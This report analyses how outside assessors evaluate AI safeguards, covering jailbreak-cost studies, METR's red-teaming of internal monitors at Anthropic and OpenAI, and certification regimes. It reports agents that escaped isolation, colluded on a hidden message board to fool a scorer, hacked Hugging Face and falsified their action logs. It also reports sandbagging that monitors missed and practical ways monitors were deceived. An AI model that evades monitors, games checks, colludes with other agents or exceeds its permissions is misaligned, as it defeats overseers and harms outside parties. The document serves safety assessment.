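The assessor needs to know what a success leads to before judging whether a given success rate is tolerable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates expected harm as the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm from a success. It then subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI.

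The following example uses the same approach with invented numbers. Each year, 1,000 inexperienced criminals try to break into the computers of small businesses. Without AI, 2% succeed, and each success costs $2 million. With full help from an AI model, 6% would succeed. The model's safeguards hold against 95% of the criminals, and the other 5% get full help. About once a year, someone publishes a method that lets everyone get past the safeguards until the developer fixes them.

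| Scenario | Successful attacks per year | Total damage | Damage added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 20 | $40 million | None |
| Model without safeguards | 60 | $120 million | $80 million |
| Safeguards, with no published method | 22 | $44 million | $4 million |
| Safeguards, with a published method repaired in one month | 25.2 | $50.3 million | $10.3 million |
| Safeguards, with a published method repaired in three months | 31.5 | $63 million | $23 million |

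Without safeguards, the model adds 40 successful attacks a year. With safeguards, only 50 of the 1,000 criminals get help, which raises each one's chance of success by four percentage points and adds two attacks. In the scenario with a one-month repair, the model adds 3.3 attacks during the unprotected month (40 × 1/12) and 1.8 during the eleven protected months (2 × 11/12). The total is about 5.2 extra attacks, or $10.3 million.

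If the developer's threshold is $12 million of added damage a year, the safeguards are adequate as long as repairs take no more than 38 days. A one-month repair meets the threshold, with $10.3 million of added damage, and a three-month repair does not. With a one-month repair, even a filter that nobody got past between published methods of bypassing it would leave $6.7 million of added damage. Repairing the current safeguards in three days would leave only $4.6 million, so an assessor who tested only the filter would miss the most important factor, repair time.

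*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates three ways AI could increase harm: a higher chance that an attack succeeds, more attacks, and attacks on larger or better-defended victims. The example includes only the first. If the model also led another 500 people to attempt attacks, or made hospitals and banks realistic targets, the added damage would be greater.

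### Four possible criteria

Developers and assessors do not always carry the calculation this far. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organization GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective. The table compares four criteria an assessor might use.

| Criterion | What it can show | What it cannot show |
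|---|---|---|
| Expert hours to defeat | How much work it takes to find a way past the safeguards | How easily others can copy the method, or what harm would follow |
| Success rate on a fixed test set | Whether safeguards have become better or worse at handling known requests | How they hold up against people who adapt |
| Comparison with freely available tools | Whether the model adds to what misusers can already do | Whether the total risk is tolerable |
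| Residual risk | Whether the expected harm that remains is below a stated limit | A trustworthy answer when the inputs are poor |

Counting the hours experts need to break safeguards is appealing because it tests the safeguards against people who are really trying to defeat them. But the result can depend considerably on how success and time are measured. In the red teaming behind *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of filters against universal jailbreaks, an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards, and participants reported their own hours. With a threshold of 30% or 70%, the same red teamers might have needed very different amounts of time.

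The research group FAR.AI expresses effort as money. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, and where the testers found none, it gives a statistical lower bound on the cost. The bound is more informative than "none found", but it holds only for the search method used, and a cleverer attacker might pay less. More importantly, only the first attacker has to discover the method, and a novice may need just ten minutes to copy what took an expert 400 hours to find. The safety case accounts for this by letting red teamers use anything already circulating, so the measured hours fall when a method leaks.

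A fixed test set is cheap to run and repeatable, so it is good for detecting accidental damage. If a filter blocked 98% of the test requests last week and 91% today, something has gone wrong. Comparing different companies' numbers is much riskier. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that testers can raise an attack success rate by counting a request as successful if any of several hundred tries works. A request with a 1% chance of working per try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

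The grader can also distort the measured attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems, each of which fails against half of all attacks. A grader that is 80% accurate on both reports a rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), an attack scored 100% when the grader looked only for refusal phrases and 50% when an AI model evaluated the answers. Assessors should treat a success rate as close to meaningless if it comes without a description of the grader and the number of tries.

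Any estimate of the harm a model adds requires comparing the model with existing tools. This comparison measures uplift, which *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. If a free program already does everything a model would do for a burglar, guarding the model achieves little. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models that anyone can download, says that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically, and that a comparison at release doesn't establish how much harm a model could do later.

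Comparing a model's risk with a baseline causes problems when it is the only test. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use different baselines, including their own previous models and their competitors' current ones. Suppose five companies in turn each release a model 10% riskier than the riskiest one already available. Each company can say that it added only a little risk, but the fifth model is 61% riskier than the original baseline. Anyone who uses this criterion should therefore keep the baseline fixed, ideally at the level of risk in a world without such models.

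Residual risk is the only one of the four that directly measures whether safeguards are good enough. The other three are best used to estimate it. Expert hours help to estimate how many people get past the safeguards, a fixed test set shows when that estimate needs revising, and the comparison supplies the baseline. Even with all three, many of the inputs to a residual risk estimate are guesses.

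### Guessed inputs

Nobody knows how many people will try to make a pathogen next year, or how long they will keep trying. Clymer and colleagues describe their uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. Anterola and colleagues calculated expected harm from cyberattacks using their own assumptions for many of the inputs. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. By comparison, losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support any number.

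One reply is to make the guessing more disciplined. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes asking several experts for ranges instead of single figures, linking their estimates to evidence such as test scores, and running many simulations that draw from those ranges. The simulations produce a range of possible harm that reflects the experts' uncertainty. This is an improvement, but it doesn't supply knowledge the experts lack, and they may all be wrong in the same way about who the attackers are.

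Another reply is to choose pessimistic values throughout, as the safety case does. But the pessimism multiplies, so if the number of attempts, the chance of getting past and the harm per success are each three times too high, the final estimate is 27 times too high. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives a similar warning about combining several 3/n bounds. Clymer and colleagues worry that overly conservative evaluations will "cry wolf" and burden companies for no good reason.

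A more useful approach is to vary the inputs and see whether the verdict changes. In the worked example, with a one-month repair, suppose the number of criminals could be anywhere from 300 to 3,000. The added damage then ranges from $3.1 million to $31 million, which includes the $12 million threshold. An honest assessor would report that the evidence doesn't settle whether the safeguards are adequate. If the range had been $1 million to $10 million, the guesswork would have mattered much less, because the whole range would be below the threshold.

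### Weak testers

A developer can get a flattering result by hiring people who aren't very good at breaking safeguards, or who have reasons not to try hard. Clymer and colleagues' safety case therefore requires red teamers who have proven skills, receive large payments for success and own no shares in the company. They would also drop contractors who perform much worse than the others. But good credentials don't prove that a team would have found the weakness in the system being tested.

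Kaur suggests measuring testers' skill directly by giving them a model already known to have the dangerous capability and recording how often they elicit it. An assessor could similarly test a safeguards team by having it attack a version of the system with a known weakness, without telling the team what the weakness is. If the team misses it, its failure to break the real system is only weak evidence that the safeguards work.

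How much a team's failure tells an assessor also depends on how often that team would defeat adequate safeguards. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team has a 90% chance of succeeding against an unsafe system and a 10% chance against an acceptable one. An assessor who thought the two equally likely and then saw the team fail should lower the probability that the system is unsafe from 50% to 10%. If the team's chance against an acceptable system were 85%, the same failure would lower it only to 40%. A team that can defeat almost any safeguards is therefore excellent for finding flaws, but its failures are weak evidence of safety.

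Skilled testers can still get a misleading result if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Clymer and colleagues set this possibility aside, partly because models in 2025 did not seem able to fake good behavior reliably enough to survive safety testing. That reason has become weaker. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that the most advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and OpenAI's Astra could, when told to, underperform without its monitors detecting it. A developer writing this safety case today would need new evidence that its model behaves the same way in tests and in real use.

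### How much risk is acceptable

Even a perfect estimate of residual risk can't show whether safeguards are adequate unless there is a limit to compare it with. Other industries have explicit limits. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

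AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes the company for not defining "severe" and for promising to reduce risk to an "acceptable" level without saying what that is. Without those definitions, an assessor cannot tell whether a numerical risk estimate meets the company's standard.

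Anterola and colleagues note that California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. That definition sets the size of the harm but not what probability of it is acceptable. Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that all companies would share, so that a company with looser standards could not pressure its competitors to match them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin to allow for incomplete tests and the possibility that people will get around safeguards, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave one out.

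Kaur shows how the required strength of evidence follows from the stakes. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The regulator should want evidence strong enough to shift the odds toward safe by a factor of 100. Getting evidence that strong for a failure rate of 0.5% rather than 1% takes about 915 independent requests without a failure. For a rate of one in 20,000 rather than one in 10,000, it takes about 92,000. People will disagree about the ratio of 100, but they can debate it openly before the test results come in.

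The aviation limit is credible partly because the Federal Aviation Administration sets it, rather than the companies that build the planes. Until someone outside the AI companies sets a limit for AI, an assessor can state which limits the safeguards would meet. In the worked example, which assumes between 300 and 3,000 criminals, the safeguards would meet any limit above $31 million a year and fail any limit below $3.1 million. For a limit between those figures, the assessor would need better evidence about how many people are likely to try.

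## What have outside assessments found so far?

Outside assessors have timed how long it takes to break the safeguards on public models and, since March 2026, tested the monitoring of AI agents inside a few companies. They found weaknesses almost everywhere they looked, but they have mostly measured something narrower than expected harm.

### How long safeguards hold

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on work with more than 30 advanced systems. To test safeguards, the institute's staff posed as attackers, with leading developers' cooperation, and looked for universal jailbreaks. They found one for every system they tested. Jailbroken models answered prohibited requests almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

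Every system failed, so the time it took to break each one is more informative. The institute compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier one in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new method. The institute credits such gains to extra layers of safeguards and to companies working harder to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

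A fortyfold increase is a real improvement, but seven hours is still only a day's work for an expert. The institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. It also cautions that the test measured whether the model complied, not whether its answers were accurate or a novice could have used them.

Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas, and protection elsewhere was much weaker. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's results, Davies (2025) reported that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The institute also found that protection varied within a single category of misuse, with some systems answering certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

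Using results from a public attack competition it had studied with the security company Gray Swan, the institute found that a model's score on a standard capability test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its safeguards, so a developer can't count on its next model being harder to misuse just because it is more capable.

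These results cover models released no later than October 2025. The institute's most important later update for safeguard testing came in February 2026, when it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can find jailbreaks, the hours experts spend finding them will become a less useful measure of how well safeguards hold. In October 2026 the institute reported that removing hazardous data before training was an effective and selective safeguard for open-weight protein models. However, someone who downloads such a model might be able to undo the safeguard with further training.

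### A comparison across companies

The institute does not name the systems it compares, so its report can't help a customer or regulator choose between them. FAR.AI's leaderboard of attack costs names the models it ranks. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to see how hard it was to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

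FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. It did break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cost varied more than a hundredfold across the four models, so the cheapest to break cost roughly $140 or less. Someone who wants to misuse a model can pick the one with the weakest safeguards, so the stronger safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol protect the public less than they seem to.

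They also cover only a modest effort. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. Even at a dollar an hour, that search would have cost $700,000, 50 times FAR.AI's figure of $14,000. A well-funded attacker could also spend far more than $14,000.

All of these tests concerned people trying to misuse a model, and not the agents that companies use internally.

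### Internal agents at four companies

In its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026 and covering February and March, METR assessed whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to nonpublic information about how they used and monitored agents.

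METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and reports of past incidents, and found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if the results were easy to check. They were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgment and anticipating an opponent. When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

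METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The companies' monitors had caught many cases of harmful behavior, but they varied in quality, and a person could disable or fool them. METR still thought monitoring the agents' written reasoning was likely to work, because the most advanced models needed to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. That conclusion depends partly on the companies' own statements that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible.

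In an update for its supporters, METR calls this the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far. METR is judging its own work, but few other assessments have covered four competing companies at once. The evidence was uneven, though, since METR had tested monitors from the inside at only one of the four.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks in March 2026 trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and contain its internal agents. He played an agent trying to cause harm undetected. Anthropic gave him substantial access, and its staff answered his questions. Charnock and colleagues describe the exercise as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

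The table groups the main weaknesses that METR (2026) reported.

| Type of weakness | What Rein found | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in coverage | Monitoring missed some agent activity | Anthropic fixed one gap within 24 hours, but Rein suspected that at least 5 to 20 basic flaws remained in the system |
| Monitors open to deception | Simple methods fooled the monitors reliably | Newer monitors were much better than older ones at spotting harmful actions that an agent had disguised |
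| Excess permissions | An agent could obtain a small amount of unmonitored computing power | Anthropic was already working on changes that Rein expected to make this unlikely |

Rein thought the monitoring would very likely catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but was much less likely to catch any particular attack. For example, if a monitor had a 20% chance (an invented figure) of catching each of 20 attacks, independently of the others, it would have a 99% chance of catching at least one but would miss 16 on average. Rein expected a later investigation to uncover most of the missed attacks, unless the agent had tampered with the monitoring first.

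The missed attacks could still matter a great deal. Rein worried that an agent might use one to prepare for something bigger, for example by planting a flaw in the company's code.

A human expert can defeat monitors that a model can't, so Rein also tested AI models. He collected 16 good ideas and 16 bad ones for getting around Anthropic's controls and asked several models to tell them apart. The best model got about 19 of the 32 right (59%). Random guessing would do at least that well almost one time in five. A human researcher who specialized in monitoring got about 90% on a sample of 12. In a separate test, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 needed hints, many attempts and full details of the monitor's instructions to produce a working method.

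This was reassuring in March 2026, but it reflected the models' limits rather than the monitors' strength. Rein wrote that much of his confidence came from "security by obscurity", since the agents usually didn't know how the monitoring worked. He expected that misaligned agents could get away with critical attacks if developers trained them on the relevant code.

Rein also had an advantage that an AI agent would lack, because nobody was monitoring his notes. METR says the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had been able to read his notes and brainstorming. An agent would face that problem, at least while it needs to plan its attack in writing.

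METR found that none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Anthropic received Rein's full 26-page account, while some of his METR colleagues received a redacted version. The public got a short summary in March and more detailed findings in May.

By July 2026, the AI Security Institute was also testing the internal monitors of leading AI companies. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. They too found several new vulnerabilities, so Anthropic's problems were probably not unusual.

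### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software by exploiting a specified flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work in isolation. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the required way. Agents given these impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

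METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that on July 8, an agent then used a gap in the isolation to set up a message board that other agents could find. Over the next five days, roughly 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Much of the traffic was about how to fool the automated scorer, which the agents expected to read their transcripts and reject any solution they had reached by the wrong method.

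On July 11, hundreds of agents began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 eventually took part, and they succeeded in breaking in. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked. They recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in to help the other agents on the board. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents were trying to get around.

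About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI had turned off Sol's cybersecurity filters for the test. METR thought the filters would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions, though it did not examine this. If so, the public version of Sol had a useful safeguard that the internal agents lacked, and the isolation meant to contain them had failed.

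Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. Government testers have had similar trouble. During a routine cybersecurity evaluation at the AI Security Institute, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Assessors who test dangerous capabilities need effective safeguards of their own. The institute has since changed its security and says more work remains.

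### Six days at OpenAI

On July 29, about two weeks after the attack ended, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR arrived at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and by mid-August they had spent six days there.

The extra visits improved the evidence considerably. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out that the selection was incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. Some overlapped with the first batch, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity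 on the board.

The assessors spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data, but they could not search the company's infrastructure themselves or run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using that model too.

The greatest difficulty was the amount of text. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain about a billion words, which would take a person more than 30 years to read full-time. So the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR accepted no payment.

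This meant relying on one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol made mistakes a careful person would not have made, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behavior was plainly malicious and deceptive. METR did not catch Sol lying, but wasn't confident it would have noticed a lie.

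The AI analysis was unreliable, but METR says that without AI help it could not have done a similar investigation in the time available. Most of the transcripts would have gone unread. Semafor treated the investigation as a test of the idea that people could use AI to counter a rogue AI, and wrote that the idea "came up short," which seems too harsh given these limits.

The investigators found that in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had falsified part of the record of its actions. These falsifications were small and obvious tests. Skillful ones would have been harder to detect, so METR could not rule out that it had missed some.

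The investigation produced an unusually detailed account of a safeguard failure, but it also had a narrow scope. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The investigation did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, the extent of the security breach, or the company's plans for preventing another one. It also excluded anything after July 13, although OpenAI has said that agents went on to compromise more of its own systems.

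METR says it knew that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this affected some judgment calls about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

### A small sample, chosen by agreement

Outsiders found problems the developers had missed, which is the clearest achievement of these assessments. METR described the vulnerabilities at both Anthropic and OpenAI as novel. Anthropic fixed one coverage gap in less than a day, which suggests that the gap had lasted because nobody knew about it. The jailbreak results are weaker evidence that outsiders find what developers miss, because developers already know that determined people can break their models, and the 10-minute attack used a published weakness.

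The number of remaining flaws is much harder to estimate. When two people search the same system independently, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of the total. If each finds 10 flaws and five are the same, the system probably has about 20 (10 × 10 ÷ 5). If nine are the same, it probably has about 11. Rein worked alone, so his figure of at least 5 to 20 remaining flaws was an informed guess.

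The assessments also provide little evidence about the industry as a whole. METR has published results from testing monitors inside two companies, using one or two people for three weeks each time. Its conclusions about monitoring at Google and Meta relied more on what the companies told it. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Anthropic pilot and the Hugging Face investigation were both short, involved few evaluators and covered a narrow range of activity.

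Assessors needed the company's agreement for all of this inside work. A developer with poor safeguards has little reason to invite anyone in, so the companies assessed so far may have better safeguards than average. But assessors look where they expect to find weaknesses, and OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood that July because something had already gone badly wrong. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either.

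The published results also don't settle whether any company's safeguards are adequate. METR's conclusion that agents could not sustain a large rogue deployment comes closest, but it depended on what models could do in early 2026. METR said that Anthropic had patched some of the vulnerabilities Rein found. A three-week test in March could not establish whether those repairs still work with newer models and after months of changes to the company's systems.

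## How does iterative assessment differ from one-off certification?

METR's test at Anthropic covered the company's monitoring as it was in March 2026. A certificate also describes the past, but it stays valid for years, and people tend to read it as describing the present. In iterative assessment, outsiders test the safeguards in rounds, the developer makes repairs between rounds, and the work continues after release. Each round's findings go out of date as quickly as a certificate's, but those of a new round soon replace them.

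### What a certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, was the first international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures an organization uses to run its AI work. According to the IEC (2023), one of the two standards bodies behind it, the standard sets out what an organization must do to establish, maintain and keep improving such a system.

IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* explains that the organization must determine the scope of its AI management system and its own role, for example as a provider or a user of AI. A developer could therefore include its customer-service chatbot, leave out its research models, and still be certified.

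Before granting the certificate, auditors interview staff, watch procedures in use and collect evidence. This main stage takes about one to three weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every 12 months. Each surveillance audit takes a third as long as the initial review, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. A companion standard, summarized in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), has rules for extra audits and for suspending or withdrawing certificates. Even ordinary certification therefore involves some repetition, but the auditors re-examine the management system.

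At the imaginary company with the biological-weapons filter, an ISO auditor might well notice the missing approvals for restored accounts. But the auditor would not try to break the filter, so the company could hold a valid certificate for a filter that an expert can break in minutes.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to testing a product. The provider of a high-risk AI system must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider does this assessment itself. The European Commission's *Article 43*, an online guide to that part of the Act, shows that biometric systems are the exception. Their providers must bring in an outside "notified body" unless they have fully applied recognized standards, in which case they can choose to do the assessment themselves.

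A notified body's certificate lasts up to four years for the listed uses and up to five for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to the European Commission's *Article 44*. The body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider doesn't correct the problem in time. A substantial modification also requires a new assessment, but for systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications. A newly published jailbreak would not trigger a new assessment under this rule, even if it made a filter useless, because it doesn't modify the system.

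Providers don't have to do any of this yet. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from the law firm Orrick, reports that amendments published in July postponed the duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In Article 43, the amending text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, changes only the paragraph about regulated products, so self-assessment and the modification rule remain. A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as the ones behind popular chatbots.

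### Why certificates go out of date

Developers keep changing the systems assessors examine. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. One product name can also cover several versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) generally treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, a setting that runs the same model with more computing power. On April 24, OpenAI added information to the card about safeguards for the interface other businesses build on. A certificate for "GPT-5.5" would have to specify whether it covered the Pro setting and this interface.

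Results can change a great deal with a new model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that in Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in about 30%. Anthropic cautioned that the test doesn't predict real-world behavior. Although the results improved, a certificate for Mythos 5 would have been a poor guide to Mythos 5.1.

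New jailbreaks can also weaken safeguards that the developer hasn't changed. In 2024 the AI Security Institute listed events that should prompt new tests of a released system, including new ways around safeguards and new agent frameworks (software for running a model as an agent).

The list also included new features, such as web search or the ability to train the model further, which can create harms that earlier tests did not cover. For example, an agent that browses the web on a user's behalf can misuse the user's accounts, which isn't possible for a chatbot that only answers questions.

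### The iterative cycle

An iterative assessment of a new product would go through eight steps:

1. Scope: The developer and the assessor agree on the safeguard requirement, the products and versions to test, and the assessor's access.
2. Test: The assessor attacks the safeguards, checks how staff operate them, and records each test in enough detail to repeat it.
3. Report privately: The assessor tells the developer about each weakness and how to reproduce it, without telling the public.
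4. Repair: The developer fixes the weakness and looks for others with the same cause.
5. Retest: The assessor repeats the original attack, tries variations on it, and checks that the repair hasn't blocked legitimate users.
6. Release: The developer decides whether to deploy the product, and the assessor confirms that the released version matches the version it tested.
7. Monitor: The developer and the assessor watch for new jailbreaks, changed settings and signs of misuse.
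8. Reopen: A trigger, such as a new model, a new tool or a serious incident, sends the process back to the first step.

Without a retest, outsiders know that a weakness existed and that the developer responded, but not whether the response worked. This happened in spring 2026, when the AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks. Its researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request in the test. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. A configuration problem in the deployed version kept the institute from verifying how well the final safeguards worked.

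### The government tests of 2025

The cycle worked better in 2025, when the government-run AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic.

In May, before OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5, AISI began attacking their safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes a loop in which AISI probed prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI tested them again. The two teams met about once a week through the launches in July and August.

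AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the cause, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, changed how it enforced its policies, or trained its filters further. Some weaknesses came from how OpenAI had configured the product, which let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. AISI found these by testing the whole product, and testing the model alone would probably have missed them.

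According to OpenAI, AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. AISI could still find universal jailbreaks toward the end of testing, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many alerts. A real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing, but OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers and let them read the reasoning of its monitoring models. These conditions made weaknesses quicker to find, so the tests don't show how long an ordinary attacker would have needed.

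CAISI assessed the security of ChatGPT Agent. It had early access to the product and attacked the released version in July. The team found two flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker take over the computer an agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. At first the team thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. After more analysis, it built an attack that worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. If the assessment had ended before that analysis, CAISI might have reported the flaws as harmless.

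Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that single evaluations are useful, but that sustained work lets outside teams learn a system well enough to find more complex weaknesses. Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI several successive versions of its filters and was in daily contact with them during critical phases. They found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic reports that it patched some of these individually, but after one universal jailbreak it restructured the whole system to deal with the underlying type of weakness.

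Most of these details come from the companies, which had an interest in presenting the work as a success. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that AISI had in-depth access, and NIST, the US agency that includes CAISI, also refers to concrete security improvements. But neither company's account gives attack success rates before and after the repairs, so it is hard to tell how large the improvement was.

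The work was also voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, although AISI had tested Mythos 5. AISI could still find problems later, but Ticong points out that its findings would come too late to change the safeguards before launch.

### Choosing how long and how often

Charnock and colleagues compare three possible durations for an embedded assessment and four ways of timing it.

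| Option | How it works | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed duration | The assessment ends on an agreed date | Both sides can plan their staff, security and access | Time may run out before the assessor understands the system or can investigate a surprise |
| Flexible duration | The assessment ends when the assessor completes set tests or reaches an agreed level of confidence | The assessor has time to pursue serious findings and rerun faulty tests | Costs are unpredictable, and the two sides may disagree about when to stop |
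| Continuous | Assessors stay long-term | There are no gaps, and assessors can follow repairs to completion | Both sides must commit staff permanently, and closeness can weaken the assessors' independence |
| Ad hoc | The two sides arrange each assessment separately | It is easy to set up and suits new methods | Gaps can be long, and a developer may invite assessors only when it expects good results |
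| Periodic | Assessments follow a fixed schedule | Assessors can check earlier repairs and compare results over time | Developers can prepare for the visit, and major changes may fall between dates |
| Event-based | A trigger, such as a new model or an incident, starts the assessment | Scarce assessors go where the risk has changed | The developer has to report the trigger, and some triggers occur only after harm |
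| Unannounced | The assessor picks a date without telling the developer | The assessor sees normal conditions, and the developer has a reason to maintain them | Vetting, equipment and interviews are hard to arrange at short notice |

A developer can combine these options, for example by scheduling quarterly assessments and adding more after major changes. Flexibility helped during METR's visit to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, when the investigators got most of their transcripts only after OpenAI extended the visit.

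Charnock and colleagues favor continuous assessment because AI companies change their internal systems so often. They cite as precedents the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear plant, and a federal banking regulator that keeps staff permanently at banks with assets above $500 billion. Where there are too few assessors, Charnock and colleagues would accept regular reviews of flexible length, with follow-ups after major events, but only as an interim arrangement.

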